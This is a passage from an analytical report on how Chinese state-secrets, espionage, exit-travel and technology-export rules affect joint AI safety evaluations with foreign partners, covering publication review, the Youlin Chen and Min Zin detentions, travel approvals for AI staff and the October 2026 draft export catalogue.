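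Researchers at CAICT or a public university face more legal risk. If the industry ministry asks CAICT to test ten domestic models before a policy meeting, the results could be a work secret even if nobody has classified them. An employee who emails them to a friend at a London nonprofit may face discipline under the secrecy rules. State security officers could also ask whether the results were data bearing on national security. If they were, the much heavier penalties of the Counter-Espionage Law would apply.

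### Review before a paper, dataset or talk

The implementing regulation requires state bodies and "units involving state secrets" to check each piece of information for secrets before publishing it. They must put the review procedure in writing and name an office to carry it out. A large university with even one classified project probably counts as such a unit. A private start-up with no classified work may not, although the general duty to keep state secrets applies to everyone.

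The regulation sets no common form, so the procedure differs between universities. Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University's review of results from foreign grants is one published example. Under the national regulation, a Chinese team that has written a paper with a foreign partner should expect roughly these steps:

1. The authors compare the paper with the lists of secret matters for their field, and with any list of work secrets that applies to them.
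2. The reviewing office checks each item, including the appendices and any dataset released with the paper.
3. If an item might be secret but is on no list, the university classifies it provisionally and sends it to the secrecy administration.
4. If nothing is secret, the authors can publish. If something is, they must remove it or keep the paper back.

The university may give a state secret to a foreign body only under separate national rules, after an assessment and with a confidentiality agreement. An American nonprofit that wants to publish its findings is unlikely to use this process.

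Datasets need more care than papers because, under the law, harmless records can become secret when someone combines or links them. The law makes institutions responsible for protecting the combined data. For example, a thousand wrong chatbot answers about government procedures, sorted by department, could show which offices use the chatbot and where it misleads their staff, even though a single answer reveals little.

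The office can review the slides for a talk abroad, but not the answers the speaker gives over dinner afterwards. The law forbids people to touch on state secrets in private contacts and correspondence, so a cautious speaker will stick to the approved material.

Universities also train their staff in these rules. In May 2024, the month the revised law took effect, the secrecy office of China University of Mining and Technology sent out its monthly study booklet, which counted as two hours of training. The booklet is marked for reading within the university but is publicly available online. In it, the office told departments to organise sessions for staff and students, especially those with access to secrets, and to look for weaknesses in their own practice.

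If someone publishes a state secret without review or after a careless review, the regulation provides for disciplining the managers and staff responsible. A manager who doesn't understand a technical paper on AI agents therefore has a personal reason to delay it.

### How a public model can produce a sensitive result

In a 2001 interpretation, China's highest court defined "intelligence" in foreign cases as matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public, or should not become public. A new result from testing an open-weight model can fit that definition even though the model itself is public, because the tester has learned something nobody else knows.

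In biology, a score showing that a model answers 70 percent of questions about pathogens is probably harmless, but the transcript may contain a working method for growing a pathogen. The questions can also be sensitive, especially if a scientist at a military or disease-control laboratory wrote them from unpublished work.

For a cyber evaluation, testers often build a copy of a real network and see whether an AI agent can break in. If the network belongs to a Chinese power company, the logs will contain information about the company's defences as well as the agent's skill. Testing the same agent on an invented network would raise far fewer legal questions.

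Testing AI models for military capabilities carries the most risk. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret, and a civilian team may never see the full list. Using real military units instead of made-up ones could turn an unobjectionable test of whether a model can plan a drone attack into a serious leak.

The recipient also matters. In a hypothetical case, a Tsinghua team could publish a table of scores in China after a secrecy review, making it available to everyone at the same time. Sending the same table privately to CAISI would instead give unpublished information about Chinese models to a US agency whose mandate includes work with the intelligence services. An official who wanted to build an espionage case would find the private transfer far easier to use. The team can lower the risk by using synthetic targets, removing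 dangerous details and publishing at home first. The review office may still refuse to approve the release, which would leave the team with a record that officials considered the material sensitive.

### Warnings from the MSS and invitations from diplomats

The Ministry of State Security has become much more public since the espionage law changed. On August 1, 2023, in the first post on its new WeChat account, it called on all of society to mobilise against espionage. On September 4, 2024, it warned students with access to sensitive research that foreign spies might recruit them through job advertisements or use "handsome men" or "beautiful women" to draw them into false romances.

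The consultancy Capvision arranges paid conversations between clients and specialists. In May 2023, after state security officers raided the firm, Chinese state television said that foreign institutions had used such consultancies to get sensitive information from Chinese experts. A foreign think tank that pays a Chinese engineer for an hour's advice on model safety makes a similar arrangement on a small scale, even if it wants only public information.

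Chinese diplomats were meanwhile asking for more international contact on AI. In October 2023 the government released its Global AI Governance Initiative, urging countries to increase "information exchange and technological cooperation" on governing AI. The following month China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which supports international research on the safety of advanced AI. China continued this policy in September 2026, when it agreed with Washington to keep discussing AI safety.

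The two messages are compatible if the government wants cooperation through channels it can supervise. An official dialogue or a CnAISDA conference fits that aim, but a private grant to one professor does not. Scientists still can't learn from the diplomats' statements which test logs are safe to share, or use those statements as a defence in an espionage investigation. A university manager who has heard both messages would probably approve the conference and hesitate over the grant.

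### Youlin Chen and Min Zin

State television reported that, in the Capvision case, a court had sentenced a senior Chinese researcher at a state-owned company, surnamed Han, to six years in prison for giving secret information to foreign clients in paid consultations. The case involved money and a commercial intermediary, so it is only loosely comparable to academic work.

The American seismologist Youlin Chen is a closer parallel to a scientist who tests AI models. Chen was born in China, lives in Boston, and studies how to tell North Korean nuclear tests from earthquakes. State security officers arrested him at Beijing's airport on November 5, 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). His wife and family adviser Eric Lebson said he had been visiting relatives and had lectured on his work at two universities. ABC News'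 *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (2026) describes only a personal trip to see his parents.

Chinese authorities charged Chen with espionage on May 1, 2025. His wife says interrogators have questioned him about his research more than 100 times, and that he waited more than 13 months to see his lawyer. Lebson says Chen never had a US security clearance and worked with Chinese academics on publicly available Chinese data. The State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the research, and one 2020 paper is marked on its cover as approved for public release.

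These details come mostly from Chen's family and its advisers. China has published no evidence against him, and its foreign ministry denied any "wrongful detention", according to CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026). If the family's account is accurate, neither open publication nor Chinese co-authors protected him. Human-rights groups have argued that the authorities can classify public data after the fact. Once a case has begun, the published law does let investigators ask the secrecy administration whether the information involved is secret.

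The better-known case is Min Zin's. He is a US citizen who founded the think tank ISP Myanmar and is a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. He took part in Myanmar's 1988 student uprising and later found asylum in the United States. Wu (2026), in *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China*, reported that he had visited China several times before and that his think tank had regular exchanges with Chinese ones. ISP Myanmar had also published on sensitive subjects such as Myanmar's rare earth exports to China.

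Min Zin disappeared on June 3, 2026, after travelling to Kunming, in Yunnan province. The two governments describe what happened very differently:

- The US State Department says that the Chinese government had invited him to an academic conference. On August 20 it designated him as wrongfully detained, as AsiaOne's *US designates American held by China as wrongfully detained* (2026) reported, which makes his release a priority for American diplomats.
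- China's foreign ministry confirmed on June 12 that he was under criminal detention on suspicion of spying and endangering national security, according to CNA's *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying* (2026). It rejected the American accusations in August and doesn't recognise the designation. It says that it handles such cases according to its laws.

Neither government has released evidence that would let an outsider decide between them. Times Higher Education's *Trump urged to raise detention of US scholar with Xi* (2026) reported in late September that nobody had seen Min Zin for more than 100 days. President Trump said on November 19 that an aide had raised both men's cases with Chinese officials during a summit in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says aide raised with Chinese side detention of two Americans* (2026). China was still holding both men then.

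Both men study subjects that matter directly to China's security, and both had worked with Chinese institutions. Chen's research also had American military funding, and Min Zin had a political past. A scientist who tests Chinese models under contract to a US government body has much more in common with them than a foreign engineer who gives one invited talk on benchmark design. A Chinese-born American who does such testing should probably take the Chen case seriously before planning even a family visit to China.

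Two cases are too few to estimate the risk, and neither involved AI. Many foreign scholars have visited China since its borders reopened and gone home without trouble. But an official invitation seems to offer limited protection. If the State Department is right about Min Zin, the Chinese government arrested him on his way to a conference it had invited him to.

### Self-censorship

Even prosecutions are hard to count. Chen was in custody for 20 months before his family made the case public, and the US administration had kept quiet to allow for diplomacy. Similar undisclosed cases may be under way now. Chinese defendants are likely to be even less visible, because they have no foreign government to publicise their detention and courts hear state-secrets cases in private.

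Self-censorship leaves even less evidence. A professor who stops answering emails from a foreign nonprofit may be afraid or just busy. A Shanghai lab that publishes its scores but not its logs may have withheld the logs because its lawyers worried about espionage law, or because it wanted to keep developers from training on its test questions. American labs also withhold logs for the second reason.

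Researchers could count papers with Chinese and American co-authors before and after 2023, but a drop wouldn't show how much the espionage law contributed. The United States also put BAAI on its Entity List in 2025, and companies in both countries now have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy. Confidential interviews would probably reveal more, although a Chinese scientist might reasonably worry about describing security fears to a foreign interviewer.

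The secrecy review leaves a record, at least inside the university, of projects that officials refuse, but not of projects that researchers decide never to submit.

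## 2025–2026: travel approval reaches private AI companies

Most Chinese citizens can go abroad without permission. For decades the main exceptions were people who worked for the state or knew its secrets. Since 2025, press reports have described officials extending similar limits to founders, executives and researchers at private AI companies. These people know the most about the unreleased models that foreign evaluators would like to test. Outsiders know of the newer limits only through journalists' anonymous sources.

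### The older system for officials and academics

The clearest published rule is in the State Secrets Law, which requires anyone whose job gives them access to classified information to get approval from the responsible department before leaving the country. The department must refuse if it believes the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. Travel restrictions continue for a set period after the person leaves the job. A computer scientist with one classified project may therefore need permission to attend a conference on an unrelated topic.

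Other limits depend on rank or employer. *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, says curbs on private trips have long applied to senior officials and to state executives with access to confidential information. In 2023, Reuters found that civil servants and employees of state-linked companies faced tighter limits on private travel and more questions about their foreign connections. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by ThePrint, says state-owned companies keep the passports of senior executives and Party officials, and that Beijing has for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists.

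Whether a professor counts as a "public official" depends partly on the professor's other duties. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that the term can include people who carry out public duties in public institutions, and that a person's post matters more than the type of employer. By that test, a dean who manages public money is more likely to count than a lecturer who only teaches and does research. The lawyers advise public officials planning a private trip, including to Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, to check the rules on registration, passport custody and approval. Those rules differ between organisations, and the notice one university needs may not be enough for another, so it is safer for a foreign host to ask the invited scientist about deadlines before fixing a date.

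An employer's approval is legally separate from an exit ban. According to Song and Guan, an employee who travels without the employer's approval, or fails to hand back a passport, has generally committed an internal administrative fault. Border officers enforce a ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed one. In practice, an employee whose employer holds their passport can't leave even without a ban. Another authority can also ban an employee from leaving after the employer has approved the trip.

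Under the State Council's new exit and entry regulation, in force since September 15, 2026, immigration officers may also ask for documents and electronic data to check the reasons for travel given in an application. The regulation makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, according to the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). A scientist could be stopped at the border if the letter describes a workshop on testing models for cyberattacks as a general technology forum.

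### The advice to avoid the United States

The Wall Street Journal reported on February 28, 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at Washington's request in 2018.

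The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* gives more detail from the same story. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, advised executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries not to visit the United States or its allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went to Western countries had to report their plans beforehand and, when they returned, what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* stresses that this was not an official travel ban.

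The duty to report contacts affects foreign safety groups even when the trip goes ahead. A researcher in London who has lunch with a visiting Chinese executive should assume that their name, and perhaps what they discussed, will appear in a report to Chinese officials. The executive has reason to stick to subjects that will look harmless there.

The Journal's sources said that the founder of a major AI start-up other than DeepSeek, whom they did not name, cancelled a US visit in 2024 on instructions from the authorities, so officials were already giving such guidance before the press learned of it. The sources also said that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. His absence is weaker evidence of official restrictions, because the summary doesn't say that anyone told him not to go. Chinese safety experts from state-backed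 institutions were able to attend the summit, though, and CnAISDA made its debut at a side event there.

### DeepSeek's passports

In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they couldn't leave the country without approval. NDTV's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*, linked this to tighter government control meant to stop leaks and keep important staff from leaving. The government also reportedly had a direct say in who could invest in DeepSeek.

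The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that the order to take the passports could have come from management or the government, and that nobody outside the company knew how many people it affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, and High-Flyer about 200.

A company that small would suffer badly if a competitor hired away five of its best researchers, so its managers had a commercial reason to hold passports even without state pressure. If they acted on their own, the measure is little evidence of what officials wanted from other developers.

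### Permission for selected staff, May 2026

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to require some people who do advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Those affected include founders, researchers and executives. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their trips to the authorities but did not necessarily need approval.

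According to Bloomberg's sources, officials choose people based on how important each one is to the country, not just on seniority or employer. An executive who handles Alibaba's advertising could therefore be free to travel while a much younger engineer who trains its models is not. It is unclear how officials assess importance or whether they would consider a safety tester important. Bloomberg's report doesn't mention safety staff, but someone who runs red-teaming at a leading developer knows the weaknesses of unreleased models, which is a plausible reason to restrict their travel.

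Much else is uncertain:

- Bloomberg's sources gave no total for the people affected and did not say which companies were involved beyond a few examples.
- They spoke only of approval from "relevant authorities". Bloomberg asked the industry ministry for comment and received no reply, but did not identify it as the body that decides.
- The reports give no count of applications, approvals or refusals, and no deadline for an answer. An official who takes a month to approve a trip can make someone miss a workshop without ever refusing permission.
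- The reports don't say what happens to someone who travels without permission.

Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg either. Most other coverage of the story adds no independent evidence. For example, heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* and Nusca's (2026) *China restricts travel for top AI talent* both rely on Bloomberg for the new requirement. Still, the Journal, The Information and Bloomberg have each used their own sources to describe limits of this general kind. Their reports make it fairly likely that officials or companies restrict some people's travel, but they don't confirm the details of Bloomberg's account.

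### Spouses and children, September 2026

Bloomberg reported on September 28, 2026, that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel abroad, even for short trips, because officials consider the executives' work critical to national security. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, cites two sources who said that agencies had already told several specialists to get their relatives' trips approved. Officials plan to add more people to the list over time.

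The measure is narrower than some headlines suggested. Bloomberg noted that it doesn't completely ban travel by the people affected or their families, and that it may not apply to the families of everyone on the list, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Chinese officials who must declare personal matters may already have to report when a spouse or child moves abroad, but needing permission for a week's holiday is a much greater restriction.

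The reports don't explain why officials included relatives. One likely reason is that an engineer who wants to leave for good would probably want to take the family, and a family trip would be the easiest way. If the relatives have to stay in China, the engineer has a strong incentive to return. Their staying may even make approval easier for an ordinary workshop, since officials can be surer that the traveller will come back.

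### The legal basis

The exit and entry regulation isn't an obvious legal basis for the reported approvals. Song and Guan write that it doesn't create a completely new system of exit approval, and that officials can't bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. An exit ban on technology grounds requires both a violation of the relevant rules and a possible danger to industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that the CAC had also tried to reassure travellers by saying the regulation was aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities.

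Some AI staff could come under the State Secrets Law instead. If a private developer does classified work for the government, its employees with access to secrets need travel approval under the published rule. For them, "relevant authorities" might mean the department responsible for the project. The law couldn't explain a requirement for an engineer who has never seen a classified document, or for that engineer's children.

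For everyone else, the requirement may come from an unpublished instruction, or from a company rule that officials asked managers to adopt. The Legislation Law limits the duties a ministry can impose, but to challenge the requirement, an engineer would need to know which ministry had acted and on what grounds. Few engineers would challenge it when officials have just described their work as vital to national security.

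### Who can attend a workshop abroad

Suppose a foreign AI safety group invites several Chinese researchers to a three-day workshop on model evaluation in Singapore. The table shows which permission each would probably need.

| Person invited | Permission to travel | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Professor on an official trip for a public university | The university's approval | Employer's rules |
| Researcher with access to state secrets | Approval from the responsible department | State Secrets Law |
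| Company employee whom officials have put on the list | Government approval | Unpublished requirement, according to Bloomberg |
| Other AI company employee | Possibly none, though some must report trips | Unpublished requirements, according to Bloomberg and the Journal; company rules |

The organisers would have the best chance with academics, whose universities at least have a procedure for approving travel. But most academics can't answer questions about an unreleased model. The company staff who can are more likely to be on the list, and may not tell the organisers so. A sensible host would invite more than one person from each company, ask early and accept a late withdrawal without pressing for a reason.

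Hong Kong would be a convenient compromise for meetings, but it may not be exempt from the approval requirement. Chinese exit law treats a trip from the mainland to Hong Kong as leaving the country. Bloomberg's reports refer to overseas travel, and the accounts of them don't make clear whether a listed engineer in Shenzhen would need approval for the short train journey there.

A job with a foreign evaluator would be much harder to arrange than a workshop visit. Someone who needs approval for a short trip would presumably need it for a two-year post, and family members who also need approval could not easily move with them. Even for employees who aren't on the list, Song and Guan recommend a compliance review before they join an overseas competitor, take a long-term role abroad or do joint research after leaving. The company's review would cover export controls, intellectual property, confidentiality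 and data. A nonprofit evaluator might test the former employer's models, so that company's lawyers would have good reason to worry about what the employee knows, even though the evaluator isn't a competitor in the usual sense.

Neither absence the Journal described involved a safety researcher. Liang and the unnamed founder run companies, and the Paris summit was political as well as technical. Bloomberg's reports, as relayed by other outlets, also give no example of officials refusing to let a safety researcher attend a meeting. Such a refusal could easily go unnoticed, because the researcher might cite a scheduling conflict to the organisers.

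Foreign rules may also keep Chinese researchers away from conferences. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference due to take place in Sydney that December, faced protests over a policy that barred submissions from researchers at institutions under US sanctions. They apologised and changed the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. If the policy had stayed, a Chinese researcher with Beijing's permission to travel might still have missed the conference. Anyone counting Chinese absences from safety meetings would need to check for visa problems and sanctions before attributing the absences to travel approval.

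### Video calls and meetings in China

Two teams can do much of the work in a joint evaluation by video call, such as agreeing on questions, comparing how they score answers, or going through a published result. A Chinese manager may also find a call easier to approve than a trip, since the engineer stays in the country and colleagues can listen in.

The limits on technical information still apply during the call. Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether remote access or even a conversation could amount to sending controlled technology or data abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* points out that outbound investment rules that took effect in July 2026 also restrict "technical guidance across borders" related to prohibited exports. Sharing a screen of private test logs could also count as a data export.

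Calls are worse than meetings in person for subjects that people don't want to discuss on a recorded line. A developer's safety lead is unlikely to describe an embarrassing test failure to a stranger in a video meeting with two managers present. Researchers often say more after they have met several times, and the reported limits make it harder for them to get to know each other. This matters most for incidents and near misses, which a company has no duty to publish and its staff may mention only to someone they trust.

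Chinese scientists don't need exit approval to attend a meeting in China. A listed engineer from Hangzhou could have taken a train to CnAISDA's closed-door evening in Shanghai in July 2026. But moving a foreign nonprofit's workshop from Singapore to Shanghai brings it under the Overseas NGO Law. The foreign participants would also face more of the personal risk. After the arrests of Youlin Chen and Min Zin, some Americans who work with government evaluators may decide not to go.

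If the Chinese engineers can't leave China and the American evaluators won't go there, the two sides could still exchange ideas through academics. A professor from Tsinghua might discuss methods in Singapore and then work with company staff in Beijing. But the professor can pass on only what the company is willing to share, and can't answer detailed questions about a model that only the company has seen.

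### Leaks, poaching and early departures

Bloomberg's sources said that preventing technology leaks was a central goal of the travel limits. Engineers know much of what makes a model good, including which experiments failed, and a foreign rival can get that knowledge by hiring one person. Officials had a recent example in Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta tried to buy it, though the sources said the limits weren't necessarily linked to that deal.

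Travel approval is at best a partial defence against losing talent and technology. It can delay a job interview in California or stop a founder from moving abroad, but it can't stop recruiters from calling, and it doesn't affect the model weights and technical papers that Chinese developers publish themselves. It hinders safety work more than theft, because an engineer needs permission to attend an open workshop abroad but can steal a training method over the internet.

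Bloomberg objected that engineers with international ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. heise online agrees that the policy could deter the specialists China wants to keep, and Herald Business' *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's warning that the family rule may discourage the industry further. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, but he was speaking about retention in general, before Bloomberg published its report on the new limits.

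This objection has some force. If officials restrict people who have become important, a talented 24-year-old graduate has a reason to take a first job in London or Singapore and see how the rules develop. But the graduate would also weigh pay, computing power, visas and family, and China's leading developers are now attractive employers. Travel limits on a few hundred people, if the number is that small, might hardly affect the decision. None of the reports has data on departures. The best test would be to track where new Chinese graduates take their first jobs over several years, because founders and senior researchers who already need approval to travel are no longer free to leave, even if they want to.

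Foreign institutions could also restrict cooperation. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' article, Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, opposes copying China's controls and wants open societies to compete with better funding and fewer barriers. But he also suggests treating "flight risk" as real when deciding who gets training, private datasets or access to frontier models, while rejecting discrimination by nationality. A foreign safety group that applied this advice carelessly might turn away a young Chinese researcher who had left home early so they could work with it.

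## 2026: technology-export rules and exit bans

The travel approvals that journalists described in 2025 and 2026 are not based on any published text. During 2026 the government also issued public rules that address the same worry, that engineers who go abroad will take technology with them. State Council Order 837, on outbound investment, took effect on July 1, and Order 841, on leaving and entering the country, took effect on September 15. In October two ministries proposed adding large AI models to the technology-export catalogue. All three measures build on older law, under which a person can export a technology just by explaining it.

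### What counts as an export

China controls technology exports through two systems. The civilian system uses a catalogue that the commerce and science ministries publish together. Exporters may not export technologies on its banned list and need a licence for those on its restricted list, as the commerce ministry explained in its July 2025 answers to reporters. They can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract.

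The State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. They mention technical secrets and technical services as well as patents, so paid advice or training counts as an export if it conveys a listed technology. Whether an unpaid project between two universities counts is less certain, because the drafters mainly had commerce in mind, but a cautious lawyer would still treat a signed research agreement as technical cooperation.

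Licensing has two stages. A Chinese lab that wants to share a restricted technology with a foreign party must first apply for a letter of intent, and it may begin substantive negotiations only after receiving the letter. The licence itself comes after the two sides have signed an agreement.

The other system, under the Export Control Law of 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. When the two ministries updated the catalogue in 2025, their announcement placed any dual-use technology under export control. The law also applies to transfers inside China, so a Chinese citizen who gives controlled technology to a foreigner at a seminar in Beijing has exported it.

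MOFCOM's October 2025 order on rare-earth technology shows how broad such a control can be. Any Chinese citizen, or any foreigner in China, can be an exporter under the order. "Technology" includes design drawings, process parameters and simulation data, and it can be exported through exchanges, testing, teaching, joint research or consulting. MOFCOM suspended the order until November 10, 2026, and Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, found no notice of an extension four days before that date. The order never applied to AI, but a similar one for AI would cover nearly everything that partners do in a joint model evaluation.

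### AI in the catalogue

CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) mostly lists technologies unrelated to computers, and its bans cover recipes for calligraphy ink and fireworks as well as satellite encryption. One ban that could affect people who test AI models covers information-security technology, including threat-detection tools, that involves state secrets and is in use in Chinese government, finance, industry or science. A test suite that a university built for a ministry's classified network might fall under this ban, but an ordinary benchmark would not.

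The restricted list has included some AI since 2020, such as speech interfaces and recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, whose listing gave Beijing a say in the app's sale. On October 16, 2026, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), issued jointly with the science ministry, proposed 40 additions in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The 23 AI entries concern large models, which would be new to the list, as well as agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries took comments until November 15.

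The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 added technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would cover large models that are trained on China's "core data", the most tightly controlled class under the data laws, and used to provide services, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). They would also cover high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. An industry researcher quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that "important" large models would be restricted rather than banned.

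The announcement doesn't mention model weights, but the large-model entries would control them in practice. The ministry says that installing a restricted model on computers abroad is an export, and installing a model requires its weights. The entries probably cover unpublished training methods too, because the ministries exempt technology already published in papers, and they would hardly need that exemption if the entries covered only finished models.

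Two of the draft's cyber entries could cover tools for testing AI models, although the ministry's explanation doesn't single out such tools. According to Xinhua's report of the ministry's briefing, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Cyber evaluators use AI for both tasks when they test models. To learn whether a model can find unknown flaws, they build software that gives the model a target program, runs its attacks and records which ones work. The same software can find flaws in real products. Under the draft, a Chinese team might need a licence to send it to a partner in London, and might be barred from sending software for getting a model to write malware that keeps changing to avoid detection. The ministry says most of the new entries have technical thresholds,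 so a simple test kit may fall below them. A table of scores should be safe to send because it doesn't show how to build either tool.

### Online access, open release and private weights

The draft is much less restrictive for foreigners who only use a model. The ministry explained that an export requires the restricted technology itself to move from China to another country. Using a model through a website, an app or an API (which lets outside software send it questions) is not an export, even if the model is on the restricted list. A foreign group with a paid account could therefore send such a model thousands of test questions without anyone in China needing an export licence. This access wouldn't let the group inspect the weights or retrain the model, which some safety tests require.

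The controls don't cover technology that is already public. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, and exporters should receive a licence almost as soon as they apply. Work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources would also get automatic licences. The joint-research provision could help a model evaluation most, but the ministry doesn't say in its explanation whether a partner's computing time or staff would count as foreign resources.

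| What the foreign partner receives | Treatment under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Online access to a restricted model | Outside the controls |
| Weights or methods already published | Outside the controls |
| A new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Unpublished weights of a restricted model, to run abroad | Licence; automatic if the work counts as joint research using foreign resources |
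| Technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Licence; automatic on the same condition |
| Technology for generating and mutating malware with AI | Banned |

American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, as Hamamoto explains, but they exclude fundamental research. That exclusion protects scientists during their work if they intend to publish it, whereas the Chinese draft protects a finding only once it is public. A Chinese and a foreign team testing an unreleased model would exchange unpublished details for months before publishing, so they would need the automatic licence for joint research.

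The ministry justified the malware ban partly as a way to keep AI under human control, and said China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted that the proposal came while Beijing and Washington were making progress in their talks on AI safety. Beijing also promised extra help for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Its members are states, so a foreign nonprofit would benefit only indirectly.

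In July 2026, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreigners' online access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The October draft is milder, but it regulates only technology exports, so it wouldn't stop officials from limiting access by other means.

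### Registration since October 16

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a technology on the draft list must first register on MOFCOM's website, even if the export had already begun. The requirement covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreign party take over its owner, and any other cases MOFCOM announces. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

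A lab that licenses a foreign evaluator to run its private weights in London would fall under the second case if the model is on the list. A lecture or a discussion of test methods falls under none of the first three cases unless it comes with a licence to use the technology.

On October 22 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and for licensing their models overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called this an approval, but the announcement only requires exporters to register and doesn't mention the ministry's consent. The two companies finished within six days, so the procedure is hardly a serious obstacle, but it does give MOFCOM advance notice of a release.

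### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus made an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company started in China and moved staff and operations to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment.

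Around the end of April, the office that handles security reviews of foreign investment blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The authorities said the deal had violated outbound-investment laws, but The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that they did not specify which ones. Neither account mentions limits on the founders' travel. Officials could have imposed such limits without a new rule, since the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2013 lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests.

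Beijing could still act against Manus after the company moved to Singapore, but an order to unwind a sale can't fully reverse the sale's effects once the two companies' engineers have begun working together. Meta can return shares and delete code, while its staff will remember what their new colleagues explained to them. Intervening before people leave makes more sense for officials who worry about know-how.

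The case is less relevant to scientific cooperation because Manus was selling a whole company and its team to a foreign competitor, which is very different from attending a three-day workshop on model testing. A closer comparison would be a group of engineers who leave a Chinese developer, move to Singapore together to found an independent evaluator, and bring their former employer's unpublished methods.

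### Order 837: staff, guidance and training abroad

The State Council published its Regulation on Outbound Investment on June 1, about a month after the Manus order. The Jerusalem Post linked the rules to moves like Manus's. But the regulation had been in preparation for more than a year, so work on it began before Meta's offer, though the deal may have influenced later drafts. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, which includes a full translation, notes that neither the text nor the official explanation mentions any specific case.

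Under Article 13, investors may not transfer banned technologies, services or related data abroad by any of these means:

- sending technical staff abroad;
- organising people to work overseas;
- giving technical guidance across borders;
- arranging training abroad.

Restricted technologies may be transferred only with authorisation. The Jerusalem Post described the rules as a ban on moving talent in sensitive sectors without approval, but Article 13 is narrower and covers only listed technology. A company may still send an engineer to Singapore to install an unlisted product or give a talk on published work.

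Article 2 applies the regulation to outbound investment, which means acquiring ownership, control, management rights or similar interests abroad through capital, financing, guarantees or other means. Organisations of any kind and individual residents can be investors. A professor who flies to Singapore to teach a week-long course on red-teaming acquires no such interest, so Article 13 doesn't apply to the trip.

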